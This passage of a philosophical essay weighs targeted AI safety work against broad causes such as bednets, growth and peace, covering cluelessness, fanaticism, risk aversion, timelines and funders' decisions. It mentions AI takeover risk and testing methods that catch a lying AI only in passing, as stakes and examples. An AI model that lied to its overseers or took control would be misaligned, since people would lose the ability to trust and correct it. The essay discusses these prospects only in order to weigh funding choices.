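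Greaves also gives the sceptic's answer, which she thinks may be correct. The sceptic says that a rational person settles on a probability, say 30%, and acts on it. Others may settle on different numbers, but that happens with most decisions. A later note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between the two forms fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

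Anthony DiGiovanni has pushed the problem furthest. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, starts from the fact that we are unaware of many possible consequences, and can describe others only vaguely. We can't give a probability to an outcome that we have never thought of. His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to believe that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences, everywhere and for all time, would expect it to do more good.
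- If our understanding of those consequences is too vague, we have no reason to expect that reasoner to favour either action, or to rank them equally.
- Our understanding is in fact that vague for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody can justify any choice by its total effect on the world. Honesty and compassion can still guide us, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. The argument attracted enough attention that the Effective Altruism Forum launched a competition for critiques of it in June 2026 (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026, *AMA*).

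### Replies to cluelessness

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from having equal reasons on both sides. He is answering a common first reply, that the effects we can't foresee are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. That reply works for the old lady, but the debate about growth supports DiGiovanni. Yudkowsky and Christiano each had specific reasons, and the reasons nobody has thought of yet may not balance exactly.

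Another reply is that we have to do something, so we may as well go with our best guess. DiGiovanni agrees that we have to choose, but says this doesn't give us a reason to choose one option over the other. Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness is a more severe form of ordinary uncertainty, and that we make trade-offs under uncertainty all the time. DiGiovanni replies that we can make such trade-offs only when we can say what the possible outcomes are.

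The most promising reply for the small-shift argument is that our guesses only have to be slightly better than chance. Suppose a reform shifts the odds by one in a million, and we assign probability q to the shift being for the better. The expected shift is (2q − 1) times one in a million. At q = 51% this is 1 in 50 million, which is still worth 200 million lives if 10^16 are at stake. At q = 50% it is zero, and at 49% the expected harm is as large as the expected good at 51%.

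So a very weak reason is enough, if we really have one. DiGiovanni doubts that we do. We never find out whether our guesses about the far future were right, and the considerations we notice may be a biased sample, for example the ones that interest us. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed an earlier conclusion, so someone who thinks a change is 51% likely to be for the better can't rule out that the next discovery will lower that to 49%.

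DiGiovanni's conclusion still seems too strong if it applies to every pair of actions. Trying to start a nuclear war and trying to prevent one both have effects that nobody can foresee, but it is hard to believe that we have no impartial reason to prefer the second. DiGiovanni would answer that we can't directly perceive which action has better total consequences, so a strong intuition about it proves little. That is a fair warning, but his premises also rely on intuitions, including one about how vague our understanding is. Anyone who doubts the conclusion more than they trust the premises can reasonably reject a premise.

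For most ordinary problems, the objection is more modest but harder to dismiss. Someone who defends debt reduction or higher birth rates by appealing to the AI transition needs a reason to think the effect on it would be good, not just that it could be enormous. Such reasons are stronger for avoiding war between great powers than for raising growth in general, because war gives governments a direct motive to cut corners on safety and doesn't make them more careful in any equally direct way.

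### Does work on AI escape?

Cluelessness is a problem for safety research too, because work intended to help can still do harm. People who favour targeted work sometimes apply it only to other people's work, arguing that we should fund safety research because nobody knows whether growth helps. But a technique that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful, which may attract investment and speed up the race. A reassuring safety test may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. And if safety research prevents AI from taking over, a dictator may gain control instead.

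DiGiovanni applies his argument to an attempt to reduce the risk from AI and finds that it does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others, with no principled way to choose between the estimates. He notes that several people have argued that mainstream work on existential risk survives this kind of scrutiny, but he thinks they need to spell out the case much more carefully.

Targeted work does have one advantage, which is that fewer steps separate it from its effect. If each step independently has a probability f of reversing the direction of the effect, the expected effect after n steps is (1 − 2f)^n times the original.

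| Chance that a step reverses the effect | 2 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.01% |

If safety research takes two steps to affect the outcome and a school reform takes ten, the research keeps about six times as much of its effect in the first row, and about 1,500 times as much in the second. Safety researchers can also check some of their steps. They can test within weeks whether a method catches a lying AI, while nobody will ever observe whether a richer Kenya made the transition go better. But someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument won't accept the numbers in the table, because they depend on our being able to list the steps and estimate how often each one backfires.

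Cluelessness therefore doesn't automatically favour AI work. Mild cluelessness weakens long, indirect arguments more than short ones, so it favours targeted work over most ordinary projects that rely on a small shift. But if cluelessness is as severe as DiGiovanni believes, the claim that AI work outweighs everything else fails too, because it also depends on knowing whether the work does more good than harm.

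Severe cluelessness may even strengthen the case for some ordinary projects. One response to it is to set aside the consequences we have no idea about and compare actions by the rest. DiGiovanni says that people who accept this should arguably give priority to helping those alive in the near future, and his *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) develops a related proposal. A bednet would then be worth buying because it protects a child from malaria, regardless of its effect on the population in 2100. AI work could be judged the same way, but with 8 billion lives at stake instead of 10^16.

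## Is it reasonable to act on a one-in-a-million change?

Suppose we do know that a reform would help, and that it would raise the chance of a good transition from 60% to 60.0001%. If a bad outcome would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the reform would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that spending the same money on malaria would certainly save 1,000 people. Many people would think it mad to choose the reform, because it will almost certainly make no difference.

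### Small chances and small changes

Some of that reaction better suits a different kind of choice, such as whether to back a project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving an otherwise doomed humanity. That project will almost certainly fail, whereas the reform makes an outcome that will probably happen anyway very slightly more likely.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nearly every choice of practical interest is like the reform. A voter's candidate could win without her vote, and humanity could survive without her donation.

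The two choices have the same expected value. Each adds one in a million to the probability of saving 8 billion people, so each saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Someone who wants to make a difference personally also has the same one-in-a-million chance of doing so with either choice. Tarsney thinks we should care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the question, because 1,000 people surviving malaria is also part of how things turn out.

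Voting and safety regulation both depend on small changes in probability, but a regulator can be much surer of making a difference than a voter can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, though it will almost certainly change nothing. Now suppose a regulation in the same country cuts each person's yearly risk of dying in a car by one in a million. It prevents about 300 deaths a year, and the regulator can be fairly sure of that because most crashes are independent of one another. The AI transition is more like the election, which has a single result that everyone shares.

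### Fanaticism

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, beats any sure good if the outcome is valuable enough. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value.

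Wilkinson admits that fanaticism goes against his own intuition, but he thinks rejecting it is worse. He points out that we handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million. These results are good reasons to distrust a feeling that a one-in-a-million chance is negligible, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10^100, which nobody has had to deal with.

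Wilkinson also argues that we should be consistent between small and large stakes. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up this consistency or accept that an imperceptible difference in probability can matter more than any difference in what is at stake.

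The small-shift argument requires much less than fanaticism, since someone can act on a one-in-a-million change and still refuse to act on one of 1 in 10^100. The size of the probability still matters when the stakes are huge. The LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that the problem of making AI safe would solve itself. People kept telling him to carry on because of the remaining 1% chance that it wouldn't. The post accepts that 1% of something huge is still huge, but adds that people should notice when their top priority has arguably become 100 times less important.

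### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why it is hard to find a comfortable position on small chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the chance, and keeps repeating the offer.

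| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 13,800 | 10^13,800 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. All three ways to respond have serious drawbacks.

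You can accept every trade, and Wilkinson defends something close to this. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless, and argue that a person who does it will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite one. She would have to give up ordinary projects for whichever religion or theory of physics offered her the best odds of an infinite reward.

You can refuse at some point, which is called being timid. You then turn down a larger reward, however vast, to avoid a 0.1% cut in your chances. One natural explanation is that value has an upper limit and you are already close to it. But if value has a limit, the importance of helping people here can depend on how many people are flourishing in distant galaxies. If enough good things had happened there long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement.

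Or you can say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first. Your preferences are then circular, so you would pay the devil a little to swap the last ticket for the first, and he could offer you the same trades again.

Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between the three. Timidity seems the least bad to me for extreme cases, but it doesn't determine where to stop. A person could refuse well before the 13,800th trade, where the chance reaches one in a million, or long after it.

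### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid acting on tiny chances is to ignore any probability below a threshold. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Regulators sometimes use a similar rule to avoid spending time on negligible risks.

The simple rule of ignoring very unlikely outcomes fails because we can divide any outcome into many unlikely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years, for example, is made up of tiny chances of many slightly different happy decades. A better version ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01%. But Tarsney points out that this version still counts small changes in middling probabilities. When the chance of a good transition rises from 60% to 60.0001%, both the good outcome and the bad one are too likely to be ignored.

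Targeted AI work and broad work therefore keep their value under this rule, unless someone thinks the danger from AI is below 0.01%. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* were much less worried than the experts, but even they put the chance of extinction from AI well above that on average. The rule can still shrink the stakes, because someone who gives less than a 0.01% chance to a future with 10^24 lives would ignore that future and count a smaller one. It hardly affects a health charity's direct benefits.

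A donor gets a very different answer if she applies the threshold to the chance that her own gift changes the outcome. Bednets pass easily, AI work with a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference counts for nothing, and broad work keeps only its direct benefits. Tarsney argues against ignoring small changes in this way, and an example with numbers illustrates his argument. Suppose an official always accepts a one-in-a-million risk in exchange for a sure benefit. A machine is about to draw a number from one to a million, and someone offers her a million deals. The first saves one life for certain but kills 1,000,001 people if the machine draws 1. The second does the same for the number 2, and so on. She accepts each deal because it adds a risk of only one in a million. Together, the deals save a million people but are certain to kill 1,000,001, because every number the machine could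 draw is covered by a deal.

Tarsney thinks a reasonable person may have no settled preference between sure benefits and tiny changes in the odds, so he doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. Such a person can repeatedly choose the sure benefit, provided she stops before her choices add up to a guaranteed loss. On this view, a donor can reasonably give to malaria nets rather than AI safety, but she can't call the opposite choice a mistake.

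### Risk aversion

Risk aversion can mean wanting above all to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, hating to spend money that achieves nothing or does harm, or distrusting projects whose odds nobody knows. Laura Duffy modelled all three attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. Among those projects, the cautious one is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire, while the bold one does more good in expectation.

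The table gives some of the results for projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 4 means at least 10,000 units of value per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can change from row to row, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Attitude to risk | Bednets | Cautious project | Bold project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
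| Neutral | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate aversion to the worst states of the world | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Strong aversion to unknown odds of changing the risk | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Moderate aversion to preventing no catastrophe, or causing one | 1 | −3 | −5 |

Aversion to risk can favour work on existential risk if the fear is of the worst outcomes, which include extinction, or bednets if the fear is that one's own efforts will fail. The fear of failing doesn't have to be extreme to favour bednets. Someone neutral about risk would give up saving 10 people for certain for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. In one of Duffy's models, someone who needs at least a 3% chance to make that trade would give to none of the existential-risk projects.

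The scores depend on a lot of guesswork. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the neutral scores fall to 2 for the cautious project and 3 for the bold one. The projects are also generic, so the results apply only to AI work that resembles them. The most useful lesson is that a safety project can still be worthwhile despite considerable doubt about the odds if it has little chance of backfiring, but not if it might speed up a race.

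Duffy's example of road safety laws gives some idea of how broad work would fare. A campaign for such laws in poorer countries has about a 24% chance of success and does about as much expected good as bednets. Even a low to moderate aversion to achieving nothing at least halves the campaign's value relative to bednets. A broad reform would lose value in the same way if its direct benefits depended on winning a vote in parliament, and its small effect on the AI transition would count for little or even against it.

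Some people prefer the surest option for a moral reason, not because they dislike risk. Contractualists think we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes Duffy's report, contractualism favours the surest global health work over preventing existential risk, even if preventing existential risk has higher expected value.

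### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney (2018) instead starts from how little we know about the rest of the world and relies on a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone accepts that we should choose the dominant option.

On its own, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people doesn't stochastically dominate saving 1,000 for certain, because the sure option is far more likely to save at least one person. But suppose we care about the total amount of good in the universe, and are so unsure of that total that each extra life raises the chance of reaching any given level by one in a trillion. Saving 1,000 people then raises that chance by one in a billion. Saving 8 billion would raise it by 0.8 percentage points,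 so a one-in-a-million chance of doing so raises it by 8 in a billion. If this holds for every level, including the extreme ones, the gamble dominates because it is more likely to reach each of them.

An extreme long shot that pays off one time in 10^20 can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than one in 10^20, however large the prize. Saving 1,000 people raises that chance by far more for most totals, so the long shot doesn't dominate saving them. Background uncertainty can therefore require us to accept moderate gambles without requiring us to accept fanatical ones.

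Background risk also limits how cautious we can be. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that, with plausible amounts of background risk, nobody who takes that risk into account and respects stochastic dominance can be averse to risk in small gambles.

For a funder who accepts this reasoning, a road safety campaign with better expected results than bednets is the better choice, despite its 24% chance of success. The same goes for targeted or broad work with a one-in-a-million effect, given the numbers above. A $100 gift to AI safety is harder to judge. If it changes the odds by one in a trillion, it can't dominate saving 1,000 people unless our uncertainty about the rest of the universe is much greater than I assumed.

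One weakness of this approach is that its verdict depends on how uncertain we should be about the total value of the universe, which nobody knows. Another is that Tarsney proposed stochastic dominance as a complete replacement for expected value, so if neither option dominates, neither is rationally better. Sempere (2022) calls this absurd in *Infinite Ethics 101*, and the principle seems more useful as a supplement to expected value. It implies that some gambles are clearly worth taking but doesn't settle the most extreme ones.

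### Judging many contributions together

Suppose 10,000 donors each raise the chance of a good transition by one in a million, and their contributions add up. Together they raise it from, say, 60% to 61%. A donor who ignores changes below one in 100,000 would dismiss her own gift but have to take the group's effect seriously.

The same difficulty arises with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 of AI work changes the odds by one in a trillion and $1 billion by one in 100,000. It would be very strange if a laboratory's research were worth funding with $1 billion from one billionaire but not with $100 from each of 10 million people. This seems a strong reason to judge small contributions as parts of a larger effort.

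Even after pooling, there is a 99% chance that the 10,000 donors change nothing. If each could instead have saved 1,000 people from malaria, the group is choosing between saving 10 million lives for certain and a 1% chance of saving 8 billion. The expected value of the AI work is still eight times higher, but a cautious group could still choose malaria nets. Pooling moves the decision from tiny probabilities, where our intuitions are worst, to probabilities that insurers and governments deal with regularly.

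Repeating a gamble helps more if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value over a long series of decisions. A foundation that makes 1,000 independent grants, each with a 1% chance of success, can expect about ten successes and has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of none. But grants that all aim at the same AI transition aren't independent, because the transition happens once.

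Wilkinson extends the point from one person's decisions to everyone's. How well the world goes depends on choices by countless people, so it may be a good policy for all of them to maximise expected value, even when the odds are tiny. This argument works well for one-in-a-million gambles. If each of 8 billion people took an independent one, about 8,000 would succeed. If the odds were 1 in 10^20, the chance of even one success would be less than one in 10 billion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, in which case some of those gambles would succeed somewhere, but a donor on Earth can reasonably want better odds.

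## How should money and effort be divided?

A funder with $1 million has to choose among worthwhile gambles. Suppose she accepts the small-shift argument that peace talks or better schools might slightly improve the odds of a good transition. Spending the same money on AI safety might improve those odds much more.

### Two projects compared

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1 million of targeted work raises the chance of a good outcome by one in 100 million, Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI work. Suppose also that $1 million of broad work raises it by a hundredth as much but saves 250 lives directly, about as many as the same money would save through bednets. The small-shift formula then gives each project's value in lives.

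| Case | Targeted work | Broad work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 lives at stake | 100 million | 1 million |
| 50 billion lives at stake | 500 | 255 |
| Only the 8 billion people alive today count | 80 | 251 |
| Same, but broad work saves only 50 lives directly | 80 | 51 |
| 50 billion at stake, targeted field has twice the money | 250 | 255 |
| 50 billion at stake, both fields have twice the money | 250 | 128 |
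| 10^16 at stake, targeted field has 200 times the money | 500,000 | 1 million |

The last three rows assume that doubling the money in a field halves what the next dollar achieves there.

With 10^16 lives at stake, broad work would have to directly save 99 million people per $1 million to match the other project, which is unrealistic. The two projects are equally good when about 25 billion lives are at stake. A funder who expects 10^16 future lives reaches that figure only if she values each of them at about 1/580,000 of a present life. She can get most of the way there by doubting that the future will be so long, since Thorstad's case of persistent risk leaves only 50 billion lives.

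Broad work's lead in the third row depends on Greaves and MacAskill's low figure of 0.1% for the risk from AI. If the risk were 5%, targeted work would save 4,000 of the people alive today and broad work about 290.

### The case for targeted work

Broad work loses to AI work in four of the seven rows, even though AI never undercuts it. A commenter made this point to Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, saying that AI work may outweigh nearly all other projects, even those that AI doesn't undercut. The team replied that AI makes some projects more valuable, but a few such cases don't show that other work usually matters as much as AI work.

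Targeted work is also less open to what Gregory Lewis calls "suspicious convergence", because people choose it for its effect on the transition. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

If two goals were unrelated, the best of 100 projects for one goal would have a 1% chance of being the best for the other. Most worthwhile goals are related, so the chance is higher, but usually still low. For example, people with very fast serves tend to be good at tennis, but the fastest server isn't the best player because the game also takes other skills.

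The small-shift argument makes it easy to reason like Oliver. Someone who has spent ten years on poverty learns that the far future may matter enormously, and concludes that relieving poverty is the best way to improve it. Lewis observes that people who argue this way tend to stop too early. They dismiss work aimed directly at the future as speculative, without checking whether the long-run effects of poverty relief are any less speculative. They also rarely ask whether another ordinary cause would have better long-run effects, and rarely change which poverty projects they support.

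Lewis accepts that a biased person can be right. Someone may also have a separate reason to favour poverty relief, such as a moral view that gives future people little weight. A project is also much more likely to be good for both goals than to be the best for both.

Lewis's warning also applies to AI work. A safety researcher who concludes that her field is best for the far future, for people alive today and for farm animals should find that coincidence a little surprising. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of this among people who work on the far future, but he suspected this was partly due to his own bias.

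### The case for broad work

AI safety is becoming more crowded. Coefficient Giving raised its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By the rule in the table, if a whole field's funding grew that much, its next dollar would do less than a third as much good. But according to the letter, more capable AI had made safety experiments more useful, and the field now lacked money and talent more than promising ideas. So the next dollar may still do almost as much good as before.

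It probably will if much more money arrives. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be more than twenty times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety work in 2025, though donors would presumably spread it over many years.

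People can't change fields as easily as money can. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) is by a biologist in their thirties who works on cures for lung disease and says they have neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction to help with AI safety. If a year of safety research really did a hundred times as much good as a year of biology, the biologist should switch even if they would be only a fiftieth as good at it as a typical researcher. A lack of skill is a good reason to stay only if the gap between the fields is much smaller than that, or if nobody in AI safety would hire the biologist. Getting hired is a real obstacle, since even MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, admits only 4-7% of applicants.

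Targeted work can also backfire. Suppose a targeted project would do a hundred times as much good as a broad one if it succeeded, but it has a 50.5% chance of helping and a 49.5% chance of doing equal harm. If the broad project is certain to help, the two have the same expected benefit. Few broad projects are certain to help, though.

Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even if AI will dominate the future, technical safety research or AI governance isn't necessarily the best way to influence it. Someone who tries to shape one powerful AI may pick the wrong system, whereas institutions and public values affect many developers, whoever turns out to lead. Vinding also suggests building up money and expertise to use later, when people know more.

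Part of this case rests on Vinding's doubts about rapid AI progress, which look weaker after the advances of 2026. The worry about backing the wrong system still seems right, but it is a stronger reason to fund work on diplomacy or institutions than to fund bednets. A funder who accepts it should therefore choose among broad projects by their likely effect on AI.

### Choices that take nothing from AI work

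Some decisions don't involve any money or time that could go to AI safety. A voter already in the polling booth, for example, only has to choose between candidates. If one of them would make war between great powers slightly less likely, that is a good reason to vote for her, even if a safety researcher could do far more good.

A health minister usually can't spend the malaria budget on AI research, and a member of parliament has to vote on the pension bill. AI work can outweigh other work only when somebody could do it instead. A volunteer who plans to spend six months campaigning for a candidate, for example, could spend those months on AI policy.

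### How timelines change the comparison

People who want to influence the transition also have to decide which dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the leverage of work in three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good the work would do if that scenario came true.

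People often argue that the earliest date deserves the most effort, because the risk of an AI takeover is highest and fewer people will be working on it. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of its researchers estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities:

- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly everything.
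- No other catastrophe ruins the future.
- Enough people with good values have power.
- Those people reflect and bargain well enough to act on their values.

| Date of full automation | First researcher | Second researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures, the future is worth about 30-50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It is worth about 55-90% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, because both researchers expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by 2045. The top of that range seems to include a mistake, since the first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would make 2035 about 75% better than 2045 instead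 of 93%.

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start now have the most leverage if transformative AI comes soon, because there would be no time to train others. Funders have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. Work on improving the futures in which humans avoid an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if transformative AI comes around 2045, because humans would then be more likely to avoid one.

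The likelihood of each date matters too. Suppose another researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if AI came in 2027, but by only 1 point if it came in 2035. By the first researcher's figures, her work would be worth 0.42 in 2027 and 0.27 in 2035. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she should double the 0.27 to 0.54, which makes preparing for 2035 the better choice.

The researchers doubt their own numbers. They had expected later dates to look better, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Their general point, that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what comes afterwards, is more reliable than the ranking.

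Forethought doesn't compare AI work with work on ordinary problems, but some of the work it favours if transformative AI arrives later is fairly broad. Examples include improving public reasoning and supporting candidates for junior offices, who could hold senior ones by 2035 or 2045. Late timelines therefore favour some slow, broad projects, because these have time to take effect and may have more leverage when they do.

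Timelines also affect when to give. The biologist reasoned that if superintelligence went badly, they wouldn't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, nobody would need much help, so it made sense to give to global health now. One reply to ScienceMon pointed out a case in between, in which savings would be very useful because AI replaces most workers, investments soar and billions of people need support. But a donor who saves for that case is betting that she will still own her investments and be free to give them away.

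Shorter timelines reduce the value of some health programmes much more than others. Deworming is heavily affected because much of its estimated benefit comes from higher earnings decades later. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* challenged the 4% annual discount rate then used by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health charities. Raising the rate to 5% would cut the estimated value of deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by about 45%, still leaving more than half. One participant in the discussion *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* replied that the relevant date is when AI makes the people these charities serve richer, which could be long after it is invented.

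### Splitting a budget between moral outlooks

A donor may be unsure whether future people should count. If only people alive today count, broad work does better in the first example, by 251 lives to 80. If 10^16 lives count, targeted work does better, by 100 million to 1 million. If she averages the two results, weighted by her confidence in each view, she would give all her money to targeted work even with only 1-in-100,000 confidence that future people count.

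Many people would rather not base everything on an outlook they almost entirely reject. They can divide the budget instead. A donor who is 70% confident that only present people count could give 70% of her money to whatever helps them most, and 30% to whatever most improves the long-term future. However, part of the money will be badly spent by the standards of each outlook, and there is no formula showing that the shares should match her confidence.

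Coefficient Giving tries to move money towards any area where the next dollar would do more good, until the returns are equal, but it still has to make some decisions about how to divide its budget between worldviews. Its leaders disagree about how much diversification is worth. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants because they diversify a portfolio of riskier bets. Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, thinks the ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates already capture that value.

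Dividing a budget by cause can create problems. The Rethink Priorities team warned that if a funder groups AI with nuclear war and pandemics and fixes the group's total budget, every extra dollar for AI comes out of the other two. Taking money from pandemic work would be a mistake if AI also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

Jackson Wagner, replying to ScienceMon, found an even split between global health and AI safety frustrating and looked for projects in between. His suggestions include easing international tensions and reforming clinical trials so that treatments discovered by AI reach patients sooner. If returns don't diminish, such a project does more for both goals than an even split when it achieves more than half as much for each goal as the best project for that goal. Someone who cares about both goals can therefore reasonably choose it even if it isn't the best project for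 either.

### What funders and advisers have done

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has moved furthest towards AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, though it would keep its existing articles and go on listing some other jobs. It judges new work by how much that work helps AI go better, which can include work on biosecurity. It calls the change a bet and still doesn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. It has since become slightly less confident that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030, and now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely.

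Coefficient Giving has expanded its AI work without abandoning other causes. It directed a total of over $1 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed over the previous decade. It also relaxed its standard for health grants from about $50 per year of healthy life saved to $100.

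Coefficient Giving, a major funder, has sped up its spending on global health. The main reason it gives is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, so it wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow. Transformative AI is a secondary reason. If the transition goes well, the world could become so rich that it needs much less health aid, so it makes sense to spend a fixed health budget sooner. The expectation of transformative AI is therefore a reason to spend faster on an ordinary problem, which is the opposite of what the negligibility argument would suggest.

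Much of the money went to work that brings benefits quickly. In August Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant, $276 million with GiveWell for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The plan could still go wrong, because the expected donations depend on the value of very volatile assets. Coefficient Giving accepts in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the money may never arrive, but considers it just as likely that there will be far more than it expects.

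GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, with a 2026 total that might exceed $1 billion. GiveWell attributes the growth to a larger research team, bigger grants and gaps left by cuts in foreign aid, and its explanation doesn't mention AI. GiveWell also lowered its threshold for funding a programme from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. The extra money therefore brings diminishing returns, but a quarter less benefit per dollar at the margin is a modest drop for so large an increase.

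Few health funders have adapted their plans to AI in any detail. In June, *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) called for proposals on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility that AI will be transformative. Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10-30 million through the call, equal to 1-3% of what it promised to GiveWell's recommendations that year.

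The call excludes catastrophic risks and projects that simply use AI as a tool. Its suggestions include building the capacity for clinical trials in poorer countries before AI produces many new treatments, and redesigning tax systems that would lose revenue if AI replaced many workers. Under both ideas, health and development funders would stay in their field but change what they do there because of AI. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) argues that people who fund work outside AI should prepare for AGI more than they do. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, was about 70% confident that some version of this was true.

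### Does talk of catastrophe reduce other concerns?

Money spent on AI safety can't also be spent on bednets, but people who start to worry about AI don't necessarily worry less about other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a narrower question, whether warnings about AI catastrophes make people less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

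Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

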